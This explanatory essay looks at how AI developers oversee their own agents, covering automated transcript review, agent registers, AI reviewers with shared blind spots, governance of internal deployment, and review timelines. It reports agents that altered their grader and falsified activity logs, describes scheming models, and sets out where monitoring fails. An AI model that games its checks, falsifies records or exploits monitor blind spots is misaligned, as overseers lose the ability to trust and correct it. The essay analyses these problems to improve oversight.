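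In practice, few cases reach a person. A second system at Anthropic examines what agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of the highest-priority ones. At half an hour each, reading those 50 would take one person 25 hours, and reading all 100,000 would take 1,250 full-time reviewers.

This is practical because software removes 99.95% of the flagged transcripts before anyone reads them, so the process depends heavily on whether it removes the right ones. Anthropic could check by having people read a random sample of the removed transcripts. If a sample of 300 contained nothing serious, the 95% upper bound on the share of serious cases would be about 1%, which still allows for up to 1,000 a week. Reading the sample would occupy four people for most of a week, which seems reasonable because the company otherwise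 has to assume what that share is.

### What happens to rules, central control and discretion?

Written rules become easier to enforce when AI agents do the work. A rule for employees works only if they know about it and choose to follow it, but a developer can build some of its rules for agents into the software that runs them. For example, it can deny an agent permission to publish software packages. This works for actions that software can recognise, such as opening a network connection. A rule against misleading summaries of experiments is harder to build in, because someone or something has to judge what is misleading. If another model checks the summaries, the developer has given that model the discretion to decide.

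Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register for agents that keep running on a standing instruction after the person who gave it has moved on. Every agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose written by the owner, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations found agents that nobody had approved, but warn that the survey is rough and that a vendor of control tools commissioned it. OpenAI's experience in July is better evidence that such a register is needed, because the company took days to find and shut down the last version of a model that staff had reported as stopped.

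A register creates work of its own. If 30,000 agents each needed renewal every 30 days, their owners would have to renew 1,000 a day, and many owners would surely approve renewals in bulk. Registering each standing instruction would be more sensible than registering every agent that carries it out.

Central decisions also become easier to make. Galbraith proposed better information systems as one remedy for an overloaded hierarchy, and AI agents leave records of their work that software can search. A few executives could therefore follow thousands of projects and redirect them all at once.

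Zinner describes a planned "eyes on everything" state in Anthropic's policy, in which the company would record critical development activity and use AI to look for security threats from insiders, both people and AI systems. The worry behind this, according to the company's share prospectus, is that as Claude speeds up the work, Anthropic "may lose visibility across certain processes", which people may find hard to understand and control. Anthropic's executives would have more information than Galbraith's managers did, but models would have selected and summarised much of it.

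When AI agents make central control easier, they also weaken employees' informal check on a developer's leaders. OpenAI's employees were able to bring Sam Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave, but leaders don't need to persuade AI agents to stay. As a project needs fewer people, fewer can refuse to work on it or tell the board about it.

People still exercise discretion, but over more work. A researcher who used to run two experiments a week may now be responsible for 40 and have time to look closely at only five. Choosing those five becomes one of her most important decisions, but she seldom finds out what she would have noticed in the other 35. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expertise include good feedback, so this is a poor way to become an expert at choosing. She may also lose the feel for training models that she acquired by doing it herself. A developer could counter both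 effects by having researchers run some experiments by hand and re-examine a few that they had accepted without a close look.

### Can AI reviewers make up the shortage?

An obvious answer to the staffing problem is to have models do the reviewing. They already do most of it at Anthropic. They can run at any hour, and a company can add more reviewing models whenever it adds agents. In principle, AI could speed up checking as much as it speeds up building.

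There is a little evidence that Anthropic uses it this way. In one week of July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part used for AI-driven work. One week is a small sample, and Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic itself cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure of attention to safety.

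The main objection to using AI reviewers is that they are learned systems too. A reviewer trained with data and rewards similar to those of the agent it checks may have the same fault and fail to flag it. The habit of mentioning goblins spread in OpenAI's models partly because models' outputs went into later training data. A less conspicuous habit could spread the same way and reach the reviewer as well.

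A second AI reviewer helps little if it shares the first one's faults, as with human reviewers who all read the same test results. If one reviewer misses 10% of serious problems, and 8% of problems are in a blind spot they share, the pair will still miss slightly more than 8%. Two copies of one model are likely to share more blind spots than two people do.

Agents may also interfere with the systems that assess them. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in July agents under evaluation at OpenAI altered the scorer that graded them and falsified logs of their activity. They conclude that the monitoring system, never the agent, should write the record of what the agent did. This is the same principle that stops traders from settling their own trades, and a developer can apply it without first solving the problem of shared faults.

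AI review is still useful despite these objections, because a reviewer with a blind spot catches problems outside it and most of the 100,000 transcripts would otherwise go unread. But the objections suggest that a developer should use its scarce human reviewers where models are likely to make the same mistake, since people add most there. They should sample the work the models passed and plant faults to see which ones the models miss. A reviewing model from another developer might have different blind spots, but the company would have to give a competitor's product access to its most sensitive work.

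### Who governs models that never leave the company?

Early frontier safety frameworks concentrated on releases. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that this leaves out the most important models. It defines *internal deployment* as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Such a system may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the version customers get, and the developer can use it to automate its own research. Stix and colleagues expected developers to use some of their most advanced systems only internally, possibly for as long as the systems were in service.

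METR's findings at Anthropic fit the first part of that forecast. The acceleration it described came from unreleased models that Anthropic had built over the previous six months. A policy that begins at release would not have covered those models while they were helping to build their successors.

Stix and colleagues are most concerned about two dangers. One is that a developer unknowingly uses a *scheming* system, which covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, to carry out research on later systems. The other is that a company gains enormous economic and political power without outsiders noticing. They recommend that developers

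- test for scheming before internal use, and put suitable controls in place
- set tiers of access that determine who may use a system and under what conditions
- create an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board to supervise decisions and enforce the policies
- share information about capabilities and safeguards with selected staff and government agencies, partly through a document they write before internal use begins
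- prepare emergency plans with governments.

They drew partly on the rules for biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, which restrict handling inside the laboratory, even before anything is sold.

Having both a team and a board makes sense if they work at different speeds. A board could decide every few weeks what kinds of access a new model should have, but it couldn't rule on each of thousands of agents. A team could watch daily use and withdraw access at once, provided it has the authority to do so and not only to advise.

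The start of internal deployment is harder to identify than a release, because researchers may try a model while it is still in training. The company would have to choose a clear event to mark the start, such as the first time a model gets write access to shared code. Colleagues would also resent having to wait for a model. If they believe it makes them 12 times as productive, a team that withholds it for two weeks will need strong backing from the chief executive.

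A safety review before internal use of an AI system is no longer only a proposal. OpenAI's November 2026 policy requires one, but doesn't specify who conducts it.

### Time to build and time to check

Even a well-designed board can't do much if the next model is ready before anyone has understood the last one. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two durations for each new generation. *Time to build* runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. *Time to check* is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review it defined beforehand. The review should cover the system's new abilities, any tasks it can no longer be trusted with, and whatever the team still can't explain.

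One concern is *review debt*, which builds up when a developer trains or deploys a new generation of AI systems before it has adequately assessed the important uncertainties and incidents from the previous one. This does not mean that checking has to be faster than building.

Suppose a company has a new model ready every 60 days and one team that needs 90 days to review each. The team finishes reviewing the sixth model on day 600, when the tenth is ready. A second team would stop the backlog from growing, but each review would still end 30 days after the next model was ready. So besides hiring more reviewers, the company would have to shorten the reviews or wait for them.

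METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of how long checking takes compared with training. It lasted from mid-August to late October, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In about the same period, Anthropic completed training runs for two new internal models. METR was studying the pace of research, not certifying each model, so those 11 weeks don't directly measure checking time, but a full review would hardly be quicker. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure, so checking may also be getting slower.

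The two numbers would be easy to manipulate. A company could start the building clock late, or define the review so narrowly that it always finishes on time. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want an independent supervisor to eventually keep both clocks. Until then, they accept that the developer will keep its own and publish its definitions. They also stress that neither number measures safety, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality.

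The clocks matter more if the developer also announces what it must finish before it takes the next step. Otherwise, it could report a growing gap every few months and carry on. But a company that waits alone may fall behind, which is the difficulty that led Anthropic to weaken its commitment to pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues would put the binding version of this rule in a contract between developers.

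Publishing the durations requires much less, and it may avoid one obstacle to outside scrutiny. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up could give others a road map. Competitors would learn from two durations how fast Anthropic was moving, but very little about what was driving the speed-up.
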